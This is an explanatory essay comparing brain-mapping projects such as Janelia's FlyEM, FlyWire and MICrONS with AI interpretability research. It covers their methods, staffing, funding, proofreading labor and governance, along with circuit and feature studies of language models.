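# Brain-mapping projects as organizational precedents for AI interpretability

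## What do mapping a brain and interpreting a neural network have in common?

Connectomics is the making and study of connectomes, maps of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the connections between them. Interpretability research explains a trained neural network's behavior from its internals. Over the past two decades, neuroscientists have moved much of their brain mapping from single laboratories to large projects with their own staff, budgets and schedules, and some supporters of interpretability want similar projects in their field. How much they can learn from the neuroscientists depends first on how similar the two kinds of work are.

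### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a nerve cell that gathers signals through branching fibers called dendrites and sends its own signal down another fiber, the axon. Neurons pass signals to each other at synapses. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) notes that a neuron may have thousands of partners, many of them far away, and that the human brain has trillions of synapses. Without its images, a connectome is a graph with a dot for each neuron and an arrow for each connected pair, usually labeled with the number of synapses between them.

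The first wiring diagram of a whole nervous system, that of the millimeter-long roundworm *C. elegans*, was published in 1986. It took a decade to make, although the worm has only about three hundred neurons. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) describes skilled researchers following each fiber from one printed image to the next with felt-tip pens. Machines now do most of that work, but the order of the steps has hardly changed. MICrONS, a project that mapped about a cubic millimeter of one mouse's visual cortex, is a convenient example because its members published the details of nearly every step.

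Connectomics relies on electron microscopes because light microscopes cannot resolve the thinnest fibers, and the tissue has to be thin enough that fibers above and below do not blur the picture. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, report cutting their sample into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometers thick. A machine did the cutting, but people watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it at once, because losing several slices in a row could have been catastrophic for the map. Five automated microscopes then imaged the slices for about six months, producing two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of pictures. Some laboratories instead scan the top of a solid block, shave it off and scan the fresh surface.

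Next, software aligns the images into a three-dimensional stack, so that each fiber lines up from one slice to the next. Popovych, Macrina and colleagues (2024), in *Petascale pipeline for precise alignment of images from serial section electron microscopy*, note that alignment errors often limit the accuracy of the next step, segmentation, which determines which pixels belong to the same neuron. Neural networks do the segmentation after training on images that people have labeled by hand. Their errors either split one neuron into pieces or fuse two neurons into one.

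Proofreading is the human work of finding and correcting those errors. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020), from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, puts this work at more than 50 person-years for one part of a fly's brain. The MICrONS group proofread only a subset of its neurons. Last comes annotation, in which people and programs label the cells by type and mark other structures. Practice varies a good deal between laboratories. In the worm procedure described in *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* (2018), three people mark the synapses independently.

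### Weights, activations, features and circuits

An artificial neural network is a long calculation. Its units, which also go by the name of neurons, each take in numbers from other units, multiply every number by a weight, add up the results and pass the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w set the strength of every connection. They and the constant b are learned during training and then stay fixed, while the unit's output a, called its activation, changes with every input. Very loosely, weights correspond to synapses and activations to nerve signals. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that engineers design the rules of training, and training then adjusts billions of weights until the network performs well. Unlike brain mappers, the network's developers have the full wiring diagram from the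 start, but they still cannot interpret it.

Part of the difficulty is that single neurons make poor units of meaning. One neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts; the technical word is polysemantic. Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that appears to stand for one concept. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ask two things of it: the pattern's activity must predict the concept, and changing that activity must change the model's behavior where the concept matters. A common working assumption is that each feature is a direction in the space of activations, so that the activations h for an input x are roughly a weighted sum of features:

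h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here φ₁ is the direction for the first feature and α₁ is how strongly the input evokes it. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have found representations that do not fit it.

A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out an identifiable task. In a graph of the whole calculation, with a node for each component and an arrow wherever information flows, a circuit is one piece. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, add that it should be the smallest piece that performs the task.

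OpenAI's example is small enough to follow from end to end. In the programming language Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The company trained language models on Python code while forcing the vast majority of their weights to zero, which left each neuron with only a few dozen connections, and then looked for the part of a model that picks the closing mark. It works in four steps:

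1. The model records single quotes in one internal channel and double quotes in another.
2. Two neurons in the first layer turn this into two new signals, one for "there is a quotation mark here" and one for which kind it is.
3. Ten layers later, an attention operation (the mechanism by which a language model moves information from one position in a text to another) uses the first signal to find the earlier mark and copies the second signal to the current position.
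4. The model predicts the matching mark.

The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), diagrams a complete circuit for closing strings, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. The researchers found that the circuit still closes strings correctly when the rest of the model is removed, and that the model fails at the task when only those few connections are removed. They also concede that their models are far smaller than the leading ones and that large parts of their own models remain unexplained.

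Ordinary large models are less well understood. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, by building a stand-in for it out of 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin, and the researchers found that features for Texas were active as it produced that answer. When they suppressed those features and switched on features for California, the answer became Sacramento, so the model does use the intermediate step. But the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Some of these limits remain. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described explanations of this kind as often incomplete and hard to scale,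 and most circuit methods account for one generated word at a time.

### The shared problem

Both fields study systems with more detail than one laboratory can examine. The MICrONS volume, a cubic millimeter of mouse brain, contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, yet it is far less than one percent of a mouse brain and about a millionth the size of a human one. A leading language model has hundreds of billions of weights, and extracting features from it yields millions of candidates to label and check. Both fields have turned to software for help. In connectomics, software does the first reading of the images and people correct its errors. Interpretability researchers increasingly use programs to find and describe features, and must then check the results.

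Both fields also rest on the hope that a complete description of the parts will explain behavior. OpenAI says that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that seeks the actual steps of a model's computation, aims to reverse engineer those steps completely. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the approach depends on believing that networks have a mechanistic description a human can understand. Not everyone in the field needs that belief. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" researchers, who want the complete account, from "pragmatic" ones, who judge a method by whether it helps with a particular safety task.

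Neuroscientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, but Jain and Lichtman, who build connectomes, write that a synthesis of its genes, development, wiring and behavior has been elusive. They blame the accumulated accidents of evolution. Kyllmann and Keesey call connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) goes further, arguing that a wiring diagram shows which parts can influence which but never what the system computes, and that AI interpretability repeats the error by making correlation maps of networks. This criticism fits some methods much better than others. One of the paper's examples is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. That is an intervention rather than a correlation, and Lindsey and colleagues'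 Texas-for-California swap is closely related.

The two fields meet in flyvis, an artificial neural network whose design follows the connectome of the fly's visual system. *FlyHack* (2026) stress-tested claims about how flyvis works and found that different circuits passed the same test, depending on how the researcher represented the network and which trained copy they examined. The wiring did not single out one mechanism, but it made the rival explanations specific enough for researchers to compare them by intervening on the network. This benefit is real, though smaller than many people expect from a complete map.

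### Who has compared the two fields

Researchers have compared interpreting neural networks to studying brains since mechanistic interpretability began. Chris Olah coined that term, which according to *Mechanistic?* (2024) first appeared in a series of posts that he and other OpenAI researchers published from March 2020. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), leaders of the field have called their work the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks". Its early studies of image-recognition networks resembled the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who won a Nobel prize for finding neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Anthropic describes its own tools as an "AI microscope". Lindsey and colleagues liken their maps to a wiring diagram of the brain, but warn that features, unlike cells, are not yet well defined.

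The most systematic comparison is by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*. They see a "joint grand challenge" in explaining how distributed mechanisms give rise to complex behavior, and they borrow a framework from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated three questions about any system that processes information. Take a cash register. What it computes is addition. How it does so is a matter of representation and procedure, such as decimal digits with carrying. What carries out the procedure may be gears or silicon. He and colleagues find that interpretability researchers have worked mostly on the third question, with some work on the second, and have neglected the first. At the level of methods, their pairings run roughly like this:

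| Question | In a brain | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What does this part respond to? | Record a neuron while presenting many stimuli | Collect the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron or feature |
| What information is present here? | Train a decoder on recorded activity | Train a probe, a small classifier, on the activations |
| Does the behavior depend on this part? | Study brain damage, or silence cells with light or magnetic pulses | Set the activation to zero or to its average |
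| Is this internal state enough to change the behavior? | Replace one state with another, which is seldom feasible | Copy in the activation from a different input |

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) argues from the history of psychology instead. In the 1950s most academic psychologists studied only stimulus and response, but in the 1960s researchers who studied mental representations took over from them. Davies and Khakzar think most deep learning research is still at the earlier stage, and that interpretability could bring about the same change. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) also starts from Marr, and points out something odd about artificial systems. Engineers understand a language model's hardware and matrix arithmetic very well, and they wrote its training objective, yet they fail to predict many of its abilities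 from any of this.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the mistakes made in brain mapping and interpretability, and I find it the most useful paper in this literature for researchers.

Both fields began with single units that seemed to represent one thing, then moved on to patterns across populations of units. Researchers in both have also mistaken the presence of information for its use. An object's category can be read from activity across much of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how a person will classify the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. The effects of damage can also mislead researchers. When experimenters briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing falters immediately, but after permanent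 damage to the region the song recovers. In a language model, later components can partly compensate for a removed one. A change after damage in either system therefore shows that a part matters in some way, but does not establish what the part does.

Nearly all of this writing compares methods and concepts, and money, staffing and authority hardly come up. He et al. come closest when they list lessons from the history of brain research, including that better tools did not automatically bring better understanding. Jain and Lichtman end with a call for "big team science" but do not discuss how to run it. The organizational comparison therefore has to draw on the record of the projects themselves.

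### The organizations

Big science is research that large teams do with large budgets, shared equipment and central planning. It can be organized in quite different ways, including as a project team or a consortium. A project team is a staffed group inside one institution that works to one defined goal under a steering committee. Janelia's fly mappers are a project team, and *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* (Cheong, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) lists the "Janelia FlyEM Project Team" among its co-authors. In a consortium, separate laboratories keep their own staff and aims but contribute to a shared product. MICrONS worked this way. Baylor College of Medicine recorded the living mouse's brain activity, the Allen Institute in Seattle sliced and imaged the tissue, and Princeton University did the fine alignment and the segmentation. Governance means the rules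 for who sets goals, who allocates money, who reviews the work and who can remove the leaders.

Three cases carry most of the evidence.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder of biomedical research, opened Janelia in 2006 and pays for it. Janelia's FlyEM team set out to map the fruit fly's nervous system. After the partial brain map of 2020, the team contributed to a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues released in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025).

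Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the Allen Institute for Brain Science in 2003 with $100 million of his own money. It aimed to produce brain atlases and datasets to a uniform standard and give them away to any laboratory that wanted them.

The European Union and national and institutional partners funded the Human Brain Project from October 2013 to September 2023. Its founders set out to simulate the human brain on supercomputers, but its governance broke down within a year.

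## How did Janelia finish the fly connectome?

On September 3, 2026, *Cell* published a map of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system. It covers the brain, the nerve cord (the insect's version of a spinal cord) and the neck fibers that join them, with about 166,700 neurons and 125 million connections. Janelia's FlyEM team had been working toward it since about 2008. In the meantime, the team made smaller maps that biologists could use, covering one column of a visual region, then seven columns, then about a third of the brain, then a nerve cord.

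### The first columns

FlyEM began with the medulla, a visual region made up of about 800 repeated columns of cells. According to Janelia's *Background*, a short history on the team's website, the project built on work by the laboratories of Dmitri Chklovskii and Rick Fetter and by Ian Meinertzhagen, a visiting scientist from Dalhousie University. At the time, people doubted that a synapse-level connectome was feasible or would be useful. The team reconstructed one column from thin slices.

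Researchers used that column to identify the circuit that detects the direction of movement in flies, a problem that had been open for about fifty years. Partway through, the team saw that it needed to follow a cell type called T4 out of the medulla and into the next region. It kept slicing, and by luck the new images caught just enough of the T4 axons.

The column also showed why the team could not map a whole brain the same way. Nobody could cut slices much thinner than 30 nanometers, so the images were about ten times coarser in depth than across each slice. The finest fibers in a fly's brain are also about 30 nanometers wide, and the team could not follow all of them from one slice to the next. The other obstacle was proofreading, the longest step, in which people had to scan the entire stack of images to check the segmentation.

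To map seven columns, the team changed its microscopes and much of its software. *Scaling Up the Connectome in the Adult Fly Brain*, a set of slides by FlyEM's manager, Stephen Plaza, reports that the team marked 38,465 receiving sites at synapses in its earlier reconstruction and 315,421 in the new one. It also reports that the team worked more than three times as fast on the new reconstruction.

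### Two years of funding at a time

Janelia funded this work in two-year terms. The best evidence is its *FlyEM Project Proposal*, an internal document from 2014 requesting support for fiscal years 2015 and 2016. It first describes the previous two years, including what had changed since the last project review, and then divides the team's effort among the new aims: 55 percent for reconstructing circuits, 12.5 percent for better reconstruction software, 11 percent for imaging, 7 percent each for sample preparation and data storage, and 3.5 percent each for new analysis tools and a way to find gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between neurons).

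The aims were specific enough for a reviewer to check two years later. One was to trace every neuron in part of the mushroom body, a center for learning and smell, within a year of imaging it. The team gave the dimensions of the block, 40 by 40 by 70 micrometers, and said it had chosen this part because its fibers branch less and belong to few cell types. It also reported failures, such as neurons that its software had wrongly merged and its proofreaders had struggled to separate.

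FlyEM preferred regions where another group at Janelia was waiting for the map. A sister project, FlyLight, had bred fly strains that let researchers label or manipulate one cell type at a time, and it already had strains for most of the medulla. Other laboratories were recording how those cells respond to images, so a biologist who found an interesting connection in the map could test it fairly soon. In its proposal, FlyEM called the groups that analyzed behavior its "customers". It had also let another Janelia laboratory take over an attempt to map the brain of a newly hatched larva.

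A nine-member steering committee, which included Plaza and Janelia's executive director, Gerry Rubin, oversaw the team. The proposal lists five of the nine as also doing the work, either as staff or as visiting or collaborating scientists, and it lists no outside reviewers. The committee was well informed but hardly independent, and its most senior member had championed the project from the start. That arrangement could easily have protected a failing project. It probably helped that the output was easy to count, and the team had to write down every two years what it had and had not finished.

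### Slower microscopes with finer images

Focused ion beam scanning electron microscopy (FIB-SEM) solved the depth problem. It images a solid block rather than slices. After each picture, a beam of gallium ions strips a few nanometers off the surface, until the block is gone. The voxels (three-dimensional pixels) measure about 8 nanometers in every direction, so software and people can follow a fiber equally well whichever way it runs.

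Choosing FIB-SEM was a bet because it was slow. Specialists initially thought it could not handle blocks larger than 30 micrometers on a side. The team needed cubes of about 100 micrometers, which have 37 times the volume, and wanted to eventually image the entire brain. Plaza argued in his slides that a slower microscope was worthwhile if it saved proofreaders' time, because one week of imaging led to about a year of proofreading.

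The proposal reduces the engineering problem to a formula:

Volume = voxel size × voxel rate × duration

The width of the finest fibers fixed the voxel size. The voxel rate depended on the strength of the electron beam and on how well the tissue took up its heavy-metal stain, and a new microscope had recently raised it threefold. Most of the remaining gain had to come from keeping a machine running longer. Early runs lasted a few days before something broke, usually the ion source. By 2014 they lasted two to three months, because the team had installed backup power and water, automatic shutdowns, and a control system that restarted the ion beam without losing a layer of tissue. The microscopes later moved into a room on its own concrete slab. In Janelia's *Unveiling the Biggest and Most Detailed Map of the Fly Brain Yet* (2020), Harald Hess, whose laboratory developed the microscopes, calls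 it the "Act of God-Proof Room."

Imaging the male fly depended heavily on keeping the microscopes running for months. The 2025 preprint by Berg and colleagues reports that seven microscopes imaged 160 trillion voxels over 13 months. Each machine therefore averaged about 670,000 voxels per second, including stoppages. At that rate, a single microscope would have needed about seven and a half years.

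The ion beam could still mill only about 100 micrometers deep, and a fly's brain is about 250 micrometers across. Ken Hayworth, then in the Hess laboratory, developed a "hot knife" that cuts the tissue into slabs 20 to 100 micrometers thick, with surfaces smooth enough for software to join the images. All this took nearly a decade, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia*, which summarizes a video from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

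### Proofreading and the Google partnership

Better images shifted the bottleneck to synapses. In a fly, one releasing site typically faces several receiving neurons, and people were marking every site by hand. Marking had taken 10 to 20 percent of the time in the earlier work, but it took almost half once segmentation improved. Marking the roughly 360,000 sites in seven columns took 2.2 person-years. Those columns are less than 1 percent of the medulla, so marking the whole region at that pace would have taken about 250 person-years. The team proposed to train a synapse detector instead, and expected it to save 30 to 50 percent of the reconstruction time.

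The proposal contains many smaller lessons like this. Proofreaders can easily join two pieces of a neuron but have trouble separating two neurons that software has fused, so the team preferred software that erred toward too many pieces. Minor inconveniences in a program led to thousands of extra mouse clicks. The team planned to give yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two fragments belong together, to less experienced people and keep its experts for the hard cases. It also built a database that recorded every change, so that many proofreaders could work on one map and see who had changed what.

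The largest gain came from a collaboration with Google. Viren Jain had run a laboratory at Janelia before moving to Google, where his group wanted a demanding test of its image-segmentation software. FlyEM was producing images faster than it could analyze them, so the two groups began to share data.

Earlier software worked in three stages. One program found the cell boundaries, another colored in the spaces between them, and a third linked the colored pieces into neurons. Google's flood-filling network replaces these stages with one neural network. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) explains that the network starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object. At each step, it uses the surrounding image and its own earlier predictions to predict where the neuron continues, then extends the filled region. The network had to be trained on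 fully traced neurons that people had checked, and FlyEM had the staff to produce them.

Rubin estimated that working with Google made the project more than ten times faster. But Rubin championed the project, and Google's contribution is hard to separate from that of the better images, which made segmentation easier for any software. People also still had to proofread the results. In the four years to January 2020, Janelia's team of tracers and proofreaders grew to nearly 50 people because Google was sending back segmented data ever faster. In 2026, Januszewski and Jain wrote that verifying and annotating a fly's neurons still takes years of human effort.

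### The team in 2019

Plaza (2019) explained the organization in *Building the Team to Build the Connectome*, a blog post published in August, about five months before the first big release. Plaza starts with two extremes. In the first, a single organization runs everything from imaging to analysis. Everyone shares a purpose and little effort is wasted, but keeping all the technology in-house is expensive, and an inward-looking team may run short of ideas. The second is a loose consortium, which is cheaper and more flexible but less efficient, and the looser it is, the more each laboratory works for itself.

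FlyEM mixed the two. It had 22 or so dedicated staff:

- about five software and algorithm engineers
- three experienced biologists
- one specialist in sample preparation
- two managers
- 11 full-time technicians who annotated and analyzed the images

The connectome was these people's only goal, while their partners had goals of their own. The Hess laboratory did the imaging, the Saalfeld laboratory did the alignment, Google did the segmentation, and the Meinertzhagen and Scheffer laboratories contributed biological analysis and theory. Plaza thinks the Google partnership worked because the two sides had clearly different roles and both wanted a large connectome. He also says it helped to put different professions close together, because biologists who knew the data kept the programmers and theorists realistic, and the technicians, who looked at the images all day, were often the first to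 notice a problem or an odd pattern.

When FlyEM needed more people temporarily, it borrowed them from Janelia's shared services, central pools of programmers and proofreaders that served the whole campus. Proofreading the next map took more than 50 person-years over about two years, or some 25 full-time people on average, which was too much work for eleven technicians. The shared pool let the team more than double its proofreading force without hiring all of those people permanently.

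Plaza was describing his own team when he presented its structure as the best of both worlds, but his account fits the later record. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the finished map in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). Janelia's library entry for the paper credits eight Janelia laboratories, FlyEM, and units called Scientific Computing and Project Pipeline Support.

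The technicians were credited as authors. Omotara Ogundeyi, Shirley Lauchie, Aya Shinomiya and Satoko Takemura were on the proofreading staff in the 2014 proposal. All four are authors of the 2020 map, and Lauchie and Takemura are also authors of the 2026 paper. Few research jobs at that level last twelve years, and experience matters in proofreading because the hardest decisions go to the people who have seen the most neurons.

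### A third of a brain

In January 2020 the team released the "hemibrain", a connectome of about 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses covering roughly a third of a female fly's brain. It included three regions that the 2014 proposal had listed as separate targets: the mushroom body, the central complex (which handles navigation), and most of one antennal lobe (which processes smell). The paper, which has 108 authors, appeared in the journal *eLife* that September.

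The Janelia team reconstructed the whole volume rather than the circuits that particular scientists wanted. Other groups had imaged large volumes before, but each laboratory traced only the neurons it cared about, which left some regions well covered and others empty. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* compares the team's approach to genomics, where individual groups once studied a few genes each and now look them up in a public genome. The team put the data online without restrictions, asked only for a citation, and built a website that anyone could search without special training. Questions such as which neurons feed into a given cell, which had often taken months to answer, now took seconds.

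The tracing was more complete in some regions of the volume than in others, though. The team reported, region by region, the share of connections for which it had traced the neurons on both sides. This was 85 percent in the stalk of the mushroom body, 19 percent in the lateral horn, another smell region, and 16 percent in a small area called the cantle. The best-covered regions were those that Janelia's own laboratories studied, as expected from how FlyEM chose its targets. The team kept publishing improved versions of the map and left the old ones online so that others could reproduce earlier analyses.

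Much of the field quickly adopted the connectome. The Simons Foundation (2021), a private funder of science, quotes the theoretical neuroscientist Larry Abbott of Columbia University, who divides fly research into "Before Connectome and After Connectome". Abbott holds a position in one of the foundation's programs but was not part of the connectome team.

### What happened to 5,000 person-years

When the project began, Rubin estimated that tracing the connections between all of the fly's roughly 100,000 neurons by hand would take 250 people two decades. He called it "a 5,000 person-year problem", and he concluded that the team would have to make the process more than 100 times as efficient. Comparing his estimate with the proofreading that the team eventually did gives these figures, at 2,000 working hours a year:

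| | Person-years | Neurons | Person-years per neuron | Time per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's estimate, by hand | 5,000 | about 100,000 | 0.05 | 100 hours |
| Hemibrain (2020) | more than 50 | about 25,000 | 0.002 | 4 hours |
| Male nervous system (2025) | 44 | 166,691 | 0.00026 | about half an hour |

The hemibrain took about 25 times less labor per neuron than Rubin had expected, and the male map about 190 times less. Both ratios somewhat overstate the labor saved.

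Rubin estimated the labor for the entire job with the tools of the time, while the later figures cover only proofreading. They exclude the engineers, the microscopists, the people at Google, and the years of work on methods. FlyEM had about 11 core staff in 2019 who were not technicians. If it had employed that many for the previous ten years, a crude correction would add 110 person-years, bringing the hemibrain to about 0.0064 person-years per neuron, roughly an eighth of Rubin's estimate. This correction attributes too much work to the hemibrain, because later maps used the same software and microscopes.

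The neurons differ too. Rubin was thinking of complete neurons, whereas the hemibrain's borders cut through many cells, and in some regions the proofreaders left most of the connections untraced. The male total includes sensory axons, which enter the nervous system from cell bodies outside it and need less tracing. The team also checked every fragment with more than 100 connections but not every smaller one. Software improved a great deal between the two maps and must account for part of the drop from four hours to half an hour, but I doubt anyone could say how much.

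### The whole nervous system, and a missed date

In January 2020, Plaza said the team expected to finish the entire nervous system in two years, according to Scientific American's *Largest Brain Wiring Diagram to Date Is Published*. Janelia was already imaging the male fly and expected to finish imaging it by the end of 2020.

The complete map came out in October 2025, more than three and a half years after Plaza's date, and *Cell* published the paper eleven months later. Before finishing it, the team released two partial maps. One covered a male nerve cord, in which Cheong and colleagues traced the pathways from the neurons that descend from the brain to the motor neurons that drive the muscles, and found that these pathways form modules. The other covered an optic lobe, one side of the visual system, from the same fly as the final map. FlyWire, a project with many contributors outside Janelia,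 had published a whole female brain in 2024, but FlyEM was the first to finish a brain together with its nerve cord in one animal, which researchers need to follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) does not mention the earlier forecast date, so the causes of the delay are partly guesswork. The images were six times the size of the hemibrain's. Proofreading took 44 person-years, about one year's work for a team of 50, so it does not explain the delay alone. Staff also had to finish the partial maps, and experts had to do the slow work of sorting the neurons into 11,691 types and matching them to earlier maps. The Covid-19 pandemic, which began two months after the forecast, may also have slowed the work.

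I think the delay did less damage than it would have to most projects, because fly researchers had the hemibrain throughout. The partial maps also improved the final one. Berg and colleagues report that they had to revise more than 44 percent of the cell types when they matched the hemibrain to FlyWire's brain, but about 4 percent of FlyWire's neurons when they later matched the male map. The two percentages count different things, but the later match clearly needed less revision.

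By then, FlyEM had also become the center of a collaboration across several countries. Janelia led the project and took the images, Google segmented them, and experts at Janelia and Cambridge shared the proofreading and labeling. In 2014, a small team at Dalhousie had done the outside proofreading.

### A well-defined problem

Rubin says that finishing the connectome, like finishing the human genome, depended on technology and "human logistics" rather than a scientific breakthrough. The problem was well defined because the fly has a finite number of neurons, which ones touch is a matter of fact, and a second person can check the same image. Managers could therefore split the job into stages, estimate the labor, compare two microscopes by the proofreading time they saved, and hand part of the work to a company.

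The team calls the map "finished" on Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* page, but it had to choose what that would mean. By some measures the map is nearly finished. Of the 141,780 neuron nuclei that software detected, 98.9 percent belong to a proofread neuron. The connections are much less complete. Software found 312 million of them, but the neurons on both sides are known for only 40.1 percent, which is the 125 million in the headline figure. About 18 percent of the connections the software reports are wrong, and it misses 19 percent of the real ones. The map is good enough for most questions about how large neurons connect, and tracing the remaining twigs would take far more work than it is worth.

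Leaving out gap junctions was more clearly a choice. In 2014 the team wrote that gap junctions can matter as much as chemical synapses and made them a separate aim. The hemibrain omitted them because they were not visible at the resolution the team needed to finish in a reasonable time. The microscope images also did not show which chemical a neuron releases, or whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell. To identify the chemicals, FlyEM relied on other projects and later on software predictions.

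Proofreading for the two large maps took about 94 person-years, but the project's cost in dollars is harder to establish. Assuming a proofreader costs $100,000 a year with overheads, proofreading cost a little over $9 million. The other costs, which were the microscopes and their special room, the engineers and Google's computing, probably came to several times as much. Janelia could sustain the project for eighteen years because the institute that owns it paid the bills. A university laboratory would have had to win a grant every few years, and in the early years most reviewers doubted that the map was worth having.

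The doubters had a case, and the team acknowledged in its 2014 proposal that a wiring diagram would not be enough. Alexander Borst, a neuroscientist at the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology in Germany and one of Rubin's collaborators, compared a connectome to a telephone book, in which one can look up a number, in an interview with Scientific American. He still expected it to save fly researchers a great deal of time. In 2020, Ruchi Parekh, who led Janelia's tracers and proofreaders, asked, "The data is there. What do you do with it?"

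In their 2020 paper *FlyWire*, Dorkenwald, McKellar and colleagues complained that paid workers had proofread the hemibrain in a closed process, and that nobody could follow a circuit beyond the part of the brain Janelia had imaged. They had images of an entire fly brain and invited anyone to help proofread it.

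## How did FlyWire and MICrONS map brains with many separate laboratories?

FlyWire's founders invited people to proofread images from Davi Bock's laboratory at Janelia, which was separate from FlyEM. Bock's laboratory had sliced and imaged the whole brain of one female fly and released the images in 2018. Other laboratories were already tracing circuits in them by hand. Dorkenwald and colleagues call that group the "walled garden" because it chose its members to avoid conflicts between laboratories working on the same circuit. In 2019, Mala Murthy's and Sebastian Seung's laboratories at Princeton started FlyWire with the opposite approach. Everyone worked in a single copy of the brain and had to share every correction.

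### One segmentation for everyone

The Princeton group began by realigning the slices, because misalignment was the main reason automatic tracing failed on these images. Its software then grouped the voxels into small clumps, each almost certainly part of a single cell, and linked neighboring clumps that seemed to belong to the same cell. The software treats each connected set of clumps as one neuron. Proofreading consists of two operations. To join two fragments, a proofreader clicks on both and the software adds a link. To separate two neurons that the software has fused, the proofreader places points on each side of the false join, and the software cuts the weakest set of links that will separate them.

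The main difficulty was speed, because a single link can change the extent of a very large neuron, and recomputing the whole neuron after every edit would have been too slow for a crowd. The group divided the brain into blocks and stored which clumps connect within each block. After an edit, the software recomputes only the affected block and a summary of how the blocks join up. In tests on 2.38 billion clumps, a join typically took about one second and a split about two. Two people can work on the same neuron because the software applies their edits one after the other.

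The database also stores the username and time of each edit. Users can view a neuron as it stood on any past date, as they can with a Wikipedia article, so other scientists can reproduce a published analysis even though the map keeps changing. The edit history also shows how much work each person did on a neuron, and FlyWire's rules for credit depend on that.

### Getting in, and getting credit

"Anyone is permitted to edit anything," according to FlyWire's community principles, but people first had to qualify for access. Newcomers took a tutorial and practiced in the "Sandbox", a complete copy of the data where mistakes didn't affect the real map. A coordinator tested them before giving them access to the real map. Professional proofreaders practiced on an average of more than 200 cells each, and trainers compared their test cells with reconstructions known to be correct. By August 2020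 the group had trained over 100 researchers from more than 30 laboratories. It later invited the top 100 players of Eyewire, an online game in which volunteers trace neurons in mouse and zebrafish tissue. These volunteers wrote their own visual guide to the fly's cell types and developed plug-ins for the software.

FlyWire was less open to outsiders. Members could not share information with anyone who had not joined, and the invitation to apply was addressed to researchers in fly neurobiology laboratories. Inside the community, every member could see every correction immediately, which created an obvious problem. One laboratory could spend months fixing a circuit, and another could publish it first. The 2023 version of the rules handles this in some detail:

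- Before publishing unreleased neurons, a user needs the agreement of every laboratory that identified them, judged them complete or made more than 10 percent of the edits.
- A laboratory that does not answer within a month may count as agreeing.
- Contributors can ask for co-authorship. A few hours or days of work may not earn it, but many days or months most likely will.
- If a contributor tries to block a paper, the other side can appeal to an advisory board, which considers how much each laboratory contributed and what it is studying.
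- Once someone has published a neuron, anyone can use that version with a citation.

These rules give a laboratory a reason to contribute without letting it reserve a region of the brain indefinitely. The one-month limit probably matters most, because otherwise a busy professor could hold up a paper by ignoring an email. In advice they wrote for themselves, FlyWire's leaders preferred "cultural norms over formal laws" and planned to try out each new way of working in shared online documents before their engineers built it into the site. FlyWire's *Consortium* page names a scientific steering group of six, none of them from Princeton, and thanks everyone who made at least one edit or labeled one neuron. Some volunteers are listed only by username.

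In return, contributors could use the map years before it was finished. Karla Kaun's laboratory at Brown University was a typical small participant. It contributed "in a minor way", through one graduate student who characterized a few neurons, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Complete map of fly brain provides a fruitful resource for neuroscientists* (2024). The laboratory then used the connectome to find a previously hidden neuron while studying how rewarding alcohol is to hungry flies. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* analyzed a version with 127,978 neurons, in which the visual regions were only about 80 percent complete.

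### Who proofread the fly's brain

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published a map of 139,255 neurons and the 54.5 million synapses between them in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. They estimate that proofreading took 33.1 person-years. This is consistent with the 3,013,513 edits the map needed, which at an average of 79 seconds each would take about 66,000 hours, or 33 years of 2,000 hours. The average comes from 29,135 timed tasks and involves some judgment, because people proofread and analyzed neurons in the same sitting. In 2020 the group had forecast 112.5 person-years for a brain of 100,000 neurons.

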